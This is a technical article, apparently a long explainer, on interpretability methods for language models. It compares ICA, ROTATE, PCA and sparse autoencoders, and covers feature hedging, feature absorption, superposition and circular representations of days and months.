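| Original | 2 | 6 |
| Divided by length | 8 | 10 |

Both changes were needed to get from 2 layers to 10. Dividing by length made the larger difference. It is also the more meaningful change, because the relaxed rule doesn't improve the axes.

Axes that pass either rule have stopped moving but may still be wrong. With only 1,000 normalised activations, 9 of the 12 layers passed the strict rule, more than passed with a million. But 1,000 activations give a very poor estimate of the covariance of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. If the true variances were all 1, the estimates would range from about 0.02 to 3.5.

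A better check would be to run ICA on two separate samples and see whether it finds the same axes in both. Liu and Han don't report such a check.

#### The cost

ICA's main attraction is that it takes little computing power. Liu and Han compare it with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the whole collection took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. ICA needs a million activations per layer, so an auditor could run it on a new model that has no published SAEs.

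### How many axes people could label

Liu and Han picked 50 components at random from each model, leaving out the unstable ones. The annotators were experts, whom the paper doesn't identify. For each component, an annotator:

- studied the tokens with the strongest scores;
- proposed a label;
- wrote sentences that should activate the component, and similar ones that shouldn't;
- revised the label until it fitted the results.

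One component in GPT-2 has the label "After". At the word "after" in "The puppy ran after the ball", it had a score of −22.7. At "through" in "The puppy ran through the ball", the score was +1.5. (The sign is arbitrary, as always with ICA.)

The annotators labelled 142 of the 150 components and had high confidence in 127 of those labels. More than a third of the components responded mainly to particular words. Others responded to phrases, sentence structure or the subject of a whole text, such as immigration policy. One Gemma component was active when the text referred back to one of two alternatives it had just introduced.

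A second expert then tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new pairs of sentences, and judged 121 to be supported and the other 6 partly supported.

These figures are encouraging, but they don't show that ICA's axes are easier to label than others, because the annotators didn't label random directions or SAE latents in the same way. That comparison matters because Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with partly random weights scored almost as well on automated labelling as fully trained ones. The second expert also saw the original labels, which may have made it easier to agree with them.

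A label could also count as "supported" when the second expert made a large correction to it. One GPT-2 component was first labelled "Scientific research, Citation". The second expert gave this label 9 out of 10 but suggested replacing it with a much narrower one, the full stop at the end of a title in a list of scientific references. Someone who relied on the first label would expect the component to respond to scientific writing in general.

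The two ends of an axis can also stand for different things, as in the earlier example h = f₁ − f₂, where a positive value meant one feature and a negative value another. The annotators labelled only the end with the strongest score, so describing the axes fully would take up to twice as many labels.

### How the components represent "bank"

To see how components work together, Liu and Han gave GPT-2 a short story that uses the word "bank" four times, twice for a financial institution and twice for the edge of a river. In the input embeddings, before the model has used any context, all four occurrences have the same components. These include components for bank or mortgage, a room or place, a group or team, and the letter B.

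By layer 10, the components differ. Each row below lists some of the five strongest:

| Meaning | Words just before "bank" | Components in layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | "Maya stopped at the" | Department, investment, dollar sign |
| River | "sitting on the grassy" | Crouching or sitting, body movement, area or field |
| Financial | "first a" | Department, investment, area or field |
| River | "then a" | Product or organisation, department, investment |

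The last row looks wrong because the sentence continues "of earth holding the river in place", but GPT-2 computes each activation using only the text up to that point. The story has just mentioned a bank with counters and vaults, so a financial meaning is still plausible.

No single component in any of the four rows represents "river bank". At the second "bank", the meaning is spread over components for posture, movement and outdoor space, so a person has to read several together.

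A label can also mislead when you read it alone. In layer 8, the component labelled "Financial" was still among the five strongest at the grassy bank, even though the context had made the meaning clear. An auditor using that component to detect discussions of finance would get a false alarm.

### ICA compared with PCA and SAEs

#### Sparse probing

Liu and Han also ran two tests from SAEBench. Sparse probing, which measures how well a few features can detect a concept, gave the clearer result. They averaged scores over eight datasets and two layers of each model. ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than PCA and ITDA, which also builds a dictionary but takes less compute than an SAE.

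The comparison with PCA is the most relevant to decorrelation, because the main difference between the two methods is how they choose the rotation.

In one layer of Gemma, Liu and Han compared ICA with SAEs that use only part of their dictionary. These SAEs scored lower than ICA, so having few axes to choose from is not enough to explain why ICA did well against SAEs.

#### Targeted probe perturbation

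The other test was targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which measures whether deleting features damages one concept without affecting related ones. ICA did better than public SAEs when the test deleted a small or medium number of features, but SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook it when the test deleted more.

We can conclude little from this, because ICA divides an activation among far fewer components than there are latents, so deleting one component can remove more of the activation than deleting one latent. Liu and Han also warn against relying on TPP alone, citing Chanin's audit of the benchmark.

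#### Overlap with SAE directions

Liu and Han tested whether the two methods find the same directions by matching each ICA component with the closest direction in a public SAE for the same layer. They measured closeness by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Most matches were moderate, with a median cosine between 0.42 and 0.44 (about 65 degrees) among the 50 components sampled in each model. For comparison, the closest of 30,000 random directions in GPT-2 would typically have a cosine of about 0.15. So the overlap is well above chance, but most ICA components are not copies of a single SAE latent.

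The closest matches had cosines of 0.68 to 0.75. These can help to check labels. A public label describes one SAE latent in Gemma as "positive affirmations and encouragement", while the matching ICA component has the label "female-centered narrative". Liu and Han tested the latent with three sentences:

| Sentence | Activation |
|---|---|
| A woman is passionate about books, travel, beauty and cheese | 99.5 |
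| The same sentence about a man | 77.0 |
| A man is passionate about cars, football and video games | 40.75 |

All three sentences are positive, so the public label doesn't explain the differences. The new label explains more, but it isn't complete either, because changing the interests made a bigger difference than changing the person's gender.

### ROTATE: finding concepts in a neuron's weights

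ICA Lens rotates activations, which requires running the model on a large amount of text. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) avoid this in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* by working with the weights of individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Their method, ROTATE, tries to split a polysemantic neuron into the separate concepts it responds to or promotes.

A neuron has input weights, which determine what activates it, and output weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream. Multiplying either set by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next token gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the scores have high kurtosis, a few tokens have scores far from the rest.

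Avrahamy and colleagues first checked whether high kurtosis indicates a neuron with one clear concept. They compared single-concept neurons identified in earlier research with random neurons in the same layers. The median kurtosis of the single-concept neurons was at the 90th percentile of the random ones in Llama-2-7B and at the 95th in OLMo-7B.

#### How ROTATE works

ROTATE looks for directions that are close to a neuron's weights w but have higher kurtosis:

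1. Rotate w to a new direction v.
2. Adjust the rotation to minimise −λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(v, w).
3. Mask the tokens that stand out in v, so that the search can't find them again.
4. Repeat the process, up to 50 times.

The first term in step 2 rewards high kurtosis, the cosine keeps v close to the original weights, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each result is called a vocabulary channel.

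One neuron in Gemma-2-2B-it activated positively on text about plus and minus signs and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". ROTATE found one input channel for "negative" and another for "until", which helps explain both activations.

ROTATE uses rotation more loosely than ICA does. It turns one vector at a time, and a suitable reflection can turn a vector into any other of the same length. The channels also don't have to be perpendicular, so they don't form a new basis.

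#### Results

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model wrote a description of each channel, and they tested the descriptions in two ways:

- **Faithfulness:** another set of sentences, written to match the description, should activate the neuron more than neutral sentences do. The score is the share of channels that pass.
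- **Completeness:** given a text that strongly activates the neuron, a language model should pick the right channel's description from five. The score is the share of correct choices.

| Test | ROTATE | SAE features | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 46–71% | 33–49% | 17–25% |
| Completeness | 49–60% | 36–49% | 20% |

ROTATE did better in every layer tested, although the comparison somewhat favours it. The SAEs had learned to describe the residual stream, not to split up neurons. Each neuron had up to 50 ROTATE channels but only 15 SAE features, so ROTATE had more chances of a good match in the completeness test. Even so, fewer than half of its channels in Gemma passed the faithfulness test.

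The researchers also removed channels from neurons' output weights and had the model turn the remaining weights into text. Removing a channel made its own tokens 87–90% less frequent, while removing a different channel from the same neuron made those tokens 14–24% more frequent. This is good evidence that the channels are separate parts of the weights, but the test doesn't measure how removing them affects the model's ordinary answers.

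FastICA did no better than chance on the same two tests. Avrahamy and colleagues applied it to the embeddings of tokens related to each neuron, not to activations, so their result doesn't contradict Liu and Han's.

ROTATE can only find concepts that show up as particular tokens. It would miss neurons that adjust the model's confidence or keep track of position in the text, for example.

### Is high kurtosis a sign of a readable axis?

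Cunningham and colleagues argue that interference from many other features should be roughly Gaussian, so a direction that follows one rare feature should stand out because its distribution has heavier tails.

In practice, a feature's kurtosis correlated only weakly with its interpretability score, at 0.24 according to the paper's text and 0.15 according to its table. The correlation between variance and interpretability was only 0.02. PCA orders its axes by variance, so this ordering is a poor guide to which axes are interpretable.

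Liu and Han measured the kurtosis of three kinds of direction. Random directions were close to Gaussian, SAE directions had clearly heavier tails, and ICA components had the heaviest. The ICA result mainly confirms that the algorithm worked, since it searches for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative because SAEs aren't trained directly for high kurtosis, although training them for sparse features pushes them in that direction.

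#### Kurtosis and context

High kurtosis may be linked to readability partly because it favours simple patterns. Liu and Han measured how much text each component needs by cutting its strongest examples down to their last few tokens. They tried pieces of up to 11 tokens and found the shortest one in which the component was still among the 15 strongest and had the same sign.

Components with higher kurtosis needed less context. The rank correlations for the three models were between −0.41 and −0.50. Some examples are:

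| Component | Excess kurtosis | Average tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| "After" | 298 | 1 |
| Gaming language | 31 | 3.2 |
| Immigration policy discussion | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Accusation of bad behaviour | 4.3 | 4.6 |

A component that responds to one word is easy to label from a few examples. An auditor is more likely to care about a component that responds to something like accusations, which would be near the bottom of a list sorted by kurtosis.

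High kurtosis can also come from an artefact. ROTATE often converged on "glitch tokens", tokens that the model rarely saw in training and whose embeddings have extreme lengths. These stand out without representing a useful concept, so Avrahamy and colleagues had to exclude the known ones from the start.

#### Components with low kurtosis

Low kurtosis may be the more useful warning. Ten of the 150 components that Liu and Han sampled have an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less. The annotators could not label six of these, labelled three with low confidence, and labelled only one with high confidence. They labelled 126 of the other 140 components with high confidence.

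The theory of ICA predicts this, because ICA chooses its rotation using only non-Gaussianity. It still has to produce an axis for every dimension, and if several of the axes are nearly Gaussian, it places them more or less arbitrarily. An auditor could use kurtosis to identify these axes and avoid reading much into them.

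## What goes wrong when concepts occur together or outnumber the dimensions?

No rotation can give each concept its own axis when there are more concepts than dimensions. Methods that minimise squared error, including PCA and SAEs, also tend to mix concepts that occur together. Networks may store related concepts along overlapping directions because the overlap is useful. In that case, removing the correlation can hide something the network has learned.

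### Which entanglement a rotation can cure

Some neurons are polysemantic only because of the choice of axes. In the 45-degree example from Shi and colleagues, a rotation restored one feature per neuron, but this worked only because the two feature directions were already perpendicular.

If the directions were 60 degrees apart, no rotation could make them perpendicular. A transform that also stretches the space could still separate them, as long as there are no more features than dimensions. ICA can do this because it whitens the data before rotating.

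Neither kind of transform is enough when there are more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in a plane, stored along directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is present, with strength 1, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative values to zero then recovers the features exactly. But if all three are present with equal strength, they cancel to give the same zero activation as when none are present, so no method can tell the two cases apart.

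The step that sets negative values to zero is essential, and a rotation doesn't include it. In the earlier example of two features sharing one number, h = f₁ − f₂, the best linear reading explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Adding the step raises this to about 99% if each feature is present in 1% of inputs.

The amount of overlap also has a lower limit. If n directions of length one share d dimensions, the average squared cosine between pairs is at least

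(n − d) / (d(n − 1))

For 73,728 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, this gives a typical cosine of at least 0.02, or an angle of about 89 degrees. These small overlaps add up. If 80 other features are active at the same strength and their overlaps have random signs, the interference on any one feature is typically about 18% of its strength.

You can't tell from neurons alone which kind of entanglement a network has, because a neuron can respond to several concepts in either case. You need to know the angles between the feature directions, which are usually what you are trying to find.

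### Features in superposition can still be identified

A network's features aren't necessarily lost when it uses superposition, even if some researchers are right that no basis then makes its activations interpretable.

Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, studies functions of the form

f(x) = σ₁(v₁ · x) + σ₂(v₂ · x) + …

Each v is a feature direction, and each σ is a curve that describes how the output responds to that feature. There can be more directions than dimensions. Liu proves that an algorithm that chooses inputs x and observes the output can find every direction whose curve isn't a straight line, as long as no two directions are nearly identical and no curve is infinitely steep.

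Each feature with a curved response occupies its own line through the origin in the function's frequency spectrum, and the algorithm searches for these lines. The curvature matters because if every response were linear, the sum would depend on x only through one combined direction, and nobody could work out which features had produced it.

Recovering features with an SAE is harder, because the activations are only a sample and can't be chosen. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that their training method still recovers all the features if the activations are sparse sums of feature directions with non-negative strengths and meet some further conditions. The method adjusts each latent's threshold so that the latent is active about as often as intended. On a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, it found more consistent features across training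 runs than the common Top-K method did.

These results show that features in superposition can be recovered under certain conditions. Nobody knows whether real models meet those conditions, so the results don't establish that existing SAEs recover real models' features.

### Feature hedging

Correlated concepts cause problems even without superposition. In the earlier example, PCA replaced two correlated concepts with their sum and difference, and SAEs can make a similar mistake. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together because this lowers its squared error. They call this feature hedging.

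Their simplest experiment has two features with perpendicular directions and an SAE with only one latent. The first feature, the parent, appears in 25% of inputs. The second, the child, appears in 20% of the inputs that contain the parent and never without it. For example, "dog" could be the parent and "golden retriever" the child.

The latent learned a direction with a child component about a quarter as large as its parent component, when ideally it would have tracked only the parent.

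A short calculation gives almost the same figure. Let the latent's direction have length one and lie at an angle θ from the parent's direction, tilted towards the child's. The squared error is sin²θ when only the parent is present (20% of inputs) and 1 − sin 2θ when both are present (5% of inputs). The average error is therefore

0.2 sin²θ + 0.05 (1 − sin 2θ)

This is 0.050 when the latent follows the parent exactly. It reaches its minimum of 0.038 at about 13 degrees, where the child's component is 0.24 times the parent's. PCA would give the same direction if it measured spread from zero instead of the mean.

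Chanin and colleagues also varied how the two features were related:

| How often the second feature appears with the first / without it | Effect on the latent for the first feature | Does a stronger sparsity penalty help? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 20% (independent) | None | Not needed |
| 20% / 0% (parent and child) | Adds some of the second feature | No |
| 20% / 10% (positive correlation) | Adds some of the second feature | Yes |
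| 10% / 20% (negative correlation) | Subtracts some of the second feature | No |

The penalty helps with positive correlation because a mixed latent also fires when the second feature appears alone, which makes the code less sparse. It doesn't discourage mixing in the other two cases, because a child feature never appears without its parent and a subtracted feature can't make the latent fire more often.

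#### Hedging in Gemma-2-2B

In a language model, Chanin and colleagues had to look for hedging indirectly. If an old latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, giving that feature a latent should draw the part out of the old one. Their test:

1. Train an SAE on 250 million tokens.
2. Make a copy with 64 extra latents.
3. Train both versions on another 250 million tokens.
4. Compare the old latents in the two versions, and measure how much of the difference lies along the 64 new directions.
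5. Subtract the result for 64 random directions.

In tests of dictionaries with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much worse in those with 4,096 or fewer, but it did not reach zero even in the largest.

In one case, a single added latent came to respond to links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used for these and other kinds of links. This looks like a parent losing the part of its child that it had absorbed into its own direction.

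The evidence of hedging is fairly strong for narrow SAEs, but the small values for wide ones are harder to interpret. Random directions may be too weak a baseline, because learned directions probably lie where activations vary most. Ordinary drift during training would probably lie there too, so a little drift could look like hedging.

### Too few active latents

A large dictionary doesn't prevent mixing if too few of its latents can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this on artificial data with five features, of which two were present on average. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with five latents learned all the features correctly when it could use two latents per input on average. When they lowered this average to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, the SAE moved away from it,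 and the latents for the other four features each picked up part of the first feature.

When the researchers reversed the correlation, the four latents picked up a negative component instead. Most concepts rarely appear together in language, so this could affect nearly every latent. The researchers suggest that a latent for French poetry, for example, might contain a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

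A larger experiment had 50 features, with 11 present on average. With only five active latents, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Researchers often compare SAEs by their error at a given sparsity, and here they would have rejected the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the limit is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error, so a better starting point would not solve the problem.

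Allowing too many active latents also causes mixing, but many latents stay correct. When the limit is too low, all of them are affected.

On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy at detecting concepts from a few latents peaked when about 200 latents were active per token. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100. When an auditor chooses between published SAEs, the sparsest may look the tidiest but have the most mixed latents.

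One proposed check uses the average absolute cosine between pairs of dictionary directions and needs no labels. Latents that share pieces of the same features overlap more, so a high average is a warning sign. In the experiment with 50 features, the average was lowest when the number of active latents was correct. For one layer of Gemma, it barely changed over a wide range of settings, so the check is better at ruling out bad settings than at finding the best one.

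### Feature absorption

A wider dictionary reduces hedging but makes another error, feature absorption, more likely. In absorption, a latent for a general concept does not fire when a more specific latent does. A latent for US cities might fire on most of them but not on New York or Detroit, which have their own latents.

Absorption happens because it makes the code sparser. Shi and colleagues set out an example with two perpendicular features, where the child appears only with the parent. Each has strength 1, and the SAE has two latents. When both features are present, it can rebuild the activation perfectly in either of these ways:

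- Both latents fire with strength 1, and each writes its own feature. The sparsity penalty counts a total of 2.
- Only the child's latent fires, with strength 1, and its direction is the sum of the two features. The penalty counts 1.

The advantage remains even if the directions are fixed at length one, because the child's latent would then need a strength of 1.41, which is still less than 2.

This example has no superposition. The right rotation would recover both features perfectly, and the SAE gets one of them wrong only because of its sparsity penalty.

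Hedging and absorption differ in several ways:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | A latent contains part of another feature | A latent stays silent on some cases of its own feature |
| Cause | Squared error | Sparsity penalty |
| Relationship needed | Any correlation | One feature appears only with the other |
| Gets worse when | The dictionary is narrower | The dictionary is wider |

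In earlier work, Chanin and others found absorption in Gemma-2-2B. One latent tracked words that begin with S, and it agreed well with a classifier trained to detect them. But it did not fire on "short", where a separate latent for that word fired instead. Deleting this separate latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, while deleting any other latent had little effect.

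Across many SAEs, average absorption rates reached about 35%. Shi and colleagues point out that these figures depend on hand-set thresholds and that the tests cover only first-letter spelling.

For an auditor, absorption may be the more dangerous of the two errors, because the texts that activate a latent don't include the cases it misses. Absorption could explain some of the gaps that Tian and colleagues found.

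### How much better can SAEs do?

Correlation alone doesn't make an SAE fail. When Chanin and colleagues gave their SAE two latents for two correlated features, it learned both correctly, whether the correlation was positive or negative, even with the weak sparsity penalty that had led to hedging before. So in principle, enough latents solve the problem for features that aren't in a hierarchy, but nobody knows how many features a language model has, and even very large SAEs seem to miss some.

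Changing the dictionary's size can't solve both problems, because improving one makes the other worse. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) likewise notes that changing an SAE's size or sparsity doesn't resolve absorption.

#### Rebalanced Matryoshka SAEs

Another option is to change the training objective. A Matryoshka SAE contains smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each is trained to reconstruct the activation by itself. A latent in the smallest dictionary still has to fire on New York, even if a larger dictionary has a specialised latent for it, so this design reduces absorption. But the inner dictionaries are narrow, which leads to hedging.

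Hedging makes a parent's latent respond more strongly when a child is present, while absorption makes it respond less. Chanin and colleagues gave the inner dictionaries less weight in training so that the two errors would roughly cancel. With one parent and three equally common children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect result.

Finding a good weight is harder when children differ in frequency. With three children present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked for all of them. At the best weight, the parent's latent still contained a little of the most common child and was slightly suppressed by the rarest.

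On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used five nested dictionaries, the largest with 32,768 latents. Giving each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved sparse probing over both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE. The targeted probe perturbation score also improved, but Chanin later audited that score and found it unreliable.

#### A larger test with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic test, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, including correlated features and hierarchies. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features to learn.

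The researchers measured how well each latent detected its closest feature, using the F1 score, which falls with false alarms and missed cases. Matryoshka SAEs did best, reaching about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained the information, and much of the loss came from the SAEs.

Making the features more correlated raised the share of variance that the SAEs explained but slightly lowered their F1 scores. Hedging would be expected to have this effect, because mixing features improves the reconstruction but makes the latents less accurate. The drop was small, so correlation is probably only one of several reasons why SAEs fall short. Chanin is an author of all these experiments on hedging and absorption, so more tests from other groups would help.

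### When overlap helps the network

The mixing errors described so far came from the tool, but the network itself may benefit from storing correlated concepts along overlapping directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, using real text and a network small enough to inspect.

They took the 10,000 most common words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing words such as "the" and "of". Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. A small network had to compress the 10,000 on-off values into far fewer numbers and then rebuild them.

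If fᵢ is 1 when word i is present and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the direction along which the network stores it, the rebuilt value is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term is the signal from the word itself, the sum over all the other words is interference, and bᵢ is a learned offset, usually negative.

In the standard account of superposition, interference is noise. The network keeps overlaps small and uses the negative offset and the ReLU to remove what remains. This makes sense if words appear independently.

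When concepts are correlated, interference can add to the signal. If the earlier concepts A and B are both stored along the same direction with length 0.71, the signal for each is 0.5, and so is the overlap. When both are present, each comes back correctly as 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but when only one is present, both come back as 0.5, which is wrong for both. The arrangement therefore works better the more often the concepts appear together.

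Prieto and colleagues found this in their trained networks. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed it with a value of 0.2. Words such as "December" brought that value closer to 1. In 81% of the test samples that contained "Christmas", the other words improved its reconstruction.

"Beatles" depended on its context even more. The network explained over half of the word's variance in real text, but almost none when the word appeared alone. The offset and the ReLU suppressed most false alarms when related words appeared without "Beatles", so the network was using helpful interference while filtering out harmful interference.

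#### Tight compression and weight decay

A tight bottleneck, where the network has far fewer dimensions than features, favours this arrangement. So does weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights.

If the network relies on filtering, it needs a direction of length about one for each word it recovers. The squared weights then add up to about 10,000 for the full vocabulary. If it stores only the main patterns of words that occur together, the total is the number of dimensions, such as 200. Weight decay penalises the second arrangement much less, but that arrangement loses whatever doesn't fit the main patterns.

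Without the ReLU, the best solution for a network of this kind is PCA. Prieto and colleagues therefore describe PCA as a form of superposition in which correlated features reinforce each other. Under tight compression, their networks with a ReLU behaved in much the same way.

With 200 dimensions, the words formed clear clusters by meaning, such as sports and names. The science cluster contained separate groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay.

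#### The circle of months

The twelve months are the clearest example. January appears with December and February more often than with August, so the correlations between months follow the cycle of the year. When the researchers applied PCA to the month columns of the data, the first two components placed the months in a circle. PCA on the directions the network had learned for the months gave a similar circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they usually appear with.

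The circle also helps the network avoid some false alarms. Mentioning December in a text raises the value for "Christmas", but if the text mentions all twelve months, their contributions nearly cancel because they point in all directions around the circle.

As the number of dimensions grew, the directions for the months became almost perpendicular and no longer formed a circle. The directions for Roman numerals, which are rarer, kept their order for longer. The same network can therefore store some concepts separately and others in overlapping groups.

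#### How far this applies to language models

These networks only rebuild a list of words, whereas a language model predicts text. The researchers also trained a small transformer to output which words had appeared so far, and again found clusters and a circle of months. This makes the explanation more plausible for language models, where other researchers have found similar shapes. But the task is still much simpler than writing or answering questions.

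Such shapes can also have causes other than correlation. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to say whether one US city lies north, south, east or west of another. Every pair of cities appeared equally often, but the network still arranged the cities like a map because the task required their coordinates.

A meaningful position also doesn't guarantee that the network represents a concept well. Even words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance fell into sensible clusters. An auditor who finds a direction among medical terms could conclude that the network represents one disease precisely, when it may encode little more than that the word tends to appear in medical texts.

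### What decorrelation can hide from an auditor

If a network has arranged its concepts according to how they occur together, the angles between their directions contain information about what it has learned. Whitening changes those angles and, in the simplest case, removes all trace of the network's arrangement.

Suppose there are as many concepts as dimensions. Let the columns of W be the concept directions, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the concepts' strengths. The activations then have covariance WΣW^T. After whitening, the products between the concept directions are

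W^T (WΣW^T)⁻¹ W = Σ⁻¹

W cancels out, so the new angles depend only on how the concepts vary together in the data. For concepts A and B, each with variance 0.16 and with a covariance of 0.06, the cosine between the whitened directions is −0.06/0.16 = −0.375, so the angle is 112 degrees. The angle is the same whether the network originally stored them 30, 60 or 90 degrees apart.

Whitening loses no information as long as the auditor keeps the whitening matrix and can invert it. But someone who looks only at the whitened directions can't see which concepts the network had placed close together. PCA without rescaling preserves the angles, and it revealed the circle of months, which is visible only when two components are viewed together.

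An auditor may need to find the overlap itself. Suppose a model used to sort job applications stores "engineer" and "man" along overlapping directions because they often appeared together in its training text. Mentioning one would slightly raise the reading for the other. A method that looks for independent features might return two separate, accurately labelled directions, and the auditor could miss the association between them.

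A mixed latent is therefore an error only relative to a stated target, as Shi and colleagues point out. A latent that combines engineers with men is wrong if the aim is to list the concepts in the data, but it may be right if the aim is to describe how the model represents them. Determining whether it is right in this second sense requires evidence about the model itself, because the SAE's squared error would favour mixing either way.

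## Can a rotation separate groups of dimensions where single axes fail?

A rotation can sometimes isolate a group of dimensions that has a clear meaning as a whole, even if no single axis in the group has one. In GPT-2 Small, a method called neighbour distance minimization (NDM) found groups that matched known steps in the model's processing much better than groups of principal components did. But NDM's groups are large, some have no clear meaning, and the method can only separate information that the network stores along perpendicular directions.

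### Why hue needs two dimensions

The beige pixel from earlier has a Cb value 13.4 below grey and a Cr value 11.6 above it. On a plot with Cb across and Cr up, it lies 139 degrees from the positive Cb axis. Pure red is at 109 degrees and pure yellow at 171, so the pixel's hue is orange. The pixel is only 18 units from the centre, compared with 135 for pure red, so its colour is weak.

Neither Cb nor Cr alone gives the hue. If you keep Y and Cr the same but move Cb to 13.4 above its grey value, the pixel turns pale purple. Rotating the axes within the Cb-Cr plane wouldn't help, because any straight axis gives the same reading for several hues. Measuring hue requires treating the plane as one unit, called a subspace. A linear transform can separate this plane from brightness, and you can then calculate the angle and distance within it.

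### Days and months on a circle

Language models have similar planes. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2's activations for the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do its activations for the months and for the years of the 20th century.

They found the circles using SAEs. Using two latents at once increases the sparsity penalty, so an SAE tends to cover a plane with many latents that point in different directions. The researchers grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and tested whether the result was a single feature with several dimensions.

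By their definition, such a feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into either:

- two parts that are independent, such as the latitude and longitude of a place;
- two parts that are never active together, such as two breeds of dog.

Real data rarely fit these conditions exactly, so the researchers scored how close each group came to being reducible. When they ranked 1,000 groups in GPT-2 as candidates for irreducible features, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Few of the other high-ranking groups were easy to interpret.

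Methods that look for single axes have trouble with a circle. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around it, the variance is the same along every axis in the plane, so PCA can't identify a unique pair of axes. The excess kurtosis is also the same along every axis, at −1.5, so kurtosis-based ICA can't either. The coordinates are uncorrelated but still dependent, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

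Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the model's activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. But GPT-2 answered only 8 of the questions correctly, so a model can have the circle without being able to do this arithmetic.

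#### Seven points or a continuous ring?

Hue is continuous, so every angle is a possible colour. Engels and colleagues suggested that the circle of days might also be continuous, because "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that they represent time. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute at most. A change of equal size outside the plane changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

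Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", most activations stayed near the direction of one of the two days. They moved towards the centre as the day became less certain, much as a colour does when it fades to grey.

The seven days appear to be separate states that share a plane. The strongest evidence is that the points between them had no effect on the predicted hour. The model was also least sensitive to small changes near the seven days, but the researchers warn that low sensitivity may not reliably identify real states. They studied only the days of the week, so concepts that vary continuously may behave differently.

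### Independent subspace analysis

Researchers were looking for independent groups of dimensions before language models existed. Independent subspace analysis (ISA) is a version of ICA in which the causes come in groups that are independent of each other, though causes within a group may be dependent. In *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz compare this to a party where several groups of people talk about unrelated topics, so that voices depend on each other only within a conversation.

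ISA first whitens the data, which leaves only a rotation to find. It then looks for the rotation that minimises the mutual information between groups. Even a perfect solution leaves the axes within each group undetermined, since you can rotate them without affecting the other groups. For colour, ISA could find the chroma plane, but its objective would not favour Cb and Cr as the plane's axes.

*Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* writes the quantity to minimise as a difference:

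dependence between groups = dependence among all coordinates − dependence within groups

ICA minimises only the first term on the right. ISA also benefits from keeping dependent coordinates together.

One way to carry out ISA is to run ICA and then group the coordinates that still depend on each other. Szabó and colleagues prove that this works under certain conditions, for example if each group has two dimensions and its distribution looks the same after a 90-degree rotation, as an evenly filled ring does. They also report that in earlier experiments, methods that searched for the groups directly sometimes gave worse results than ICA followed by grouping. *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the 'Curse of Dimensionality'* (Szabó and Lőrincz, 2007) applies the same approach to groups of unknown size.

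A subspace can also be more useful than any one of its axes. Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, projected photographs onto subspaces and measured the length of each projection. These lengths indicated a pattern's presence even when its exact position shifted, much like the responses of certain cells in the visual cortex.

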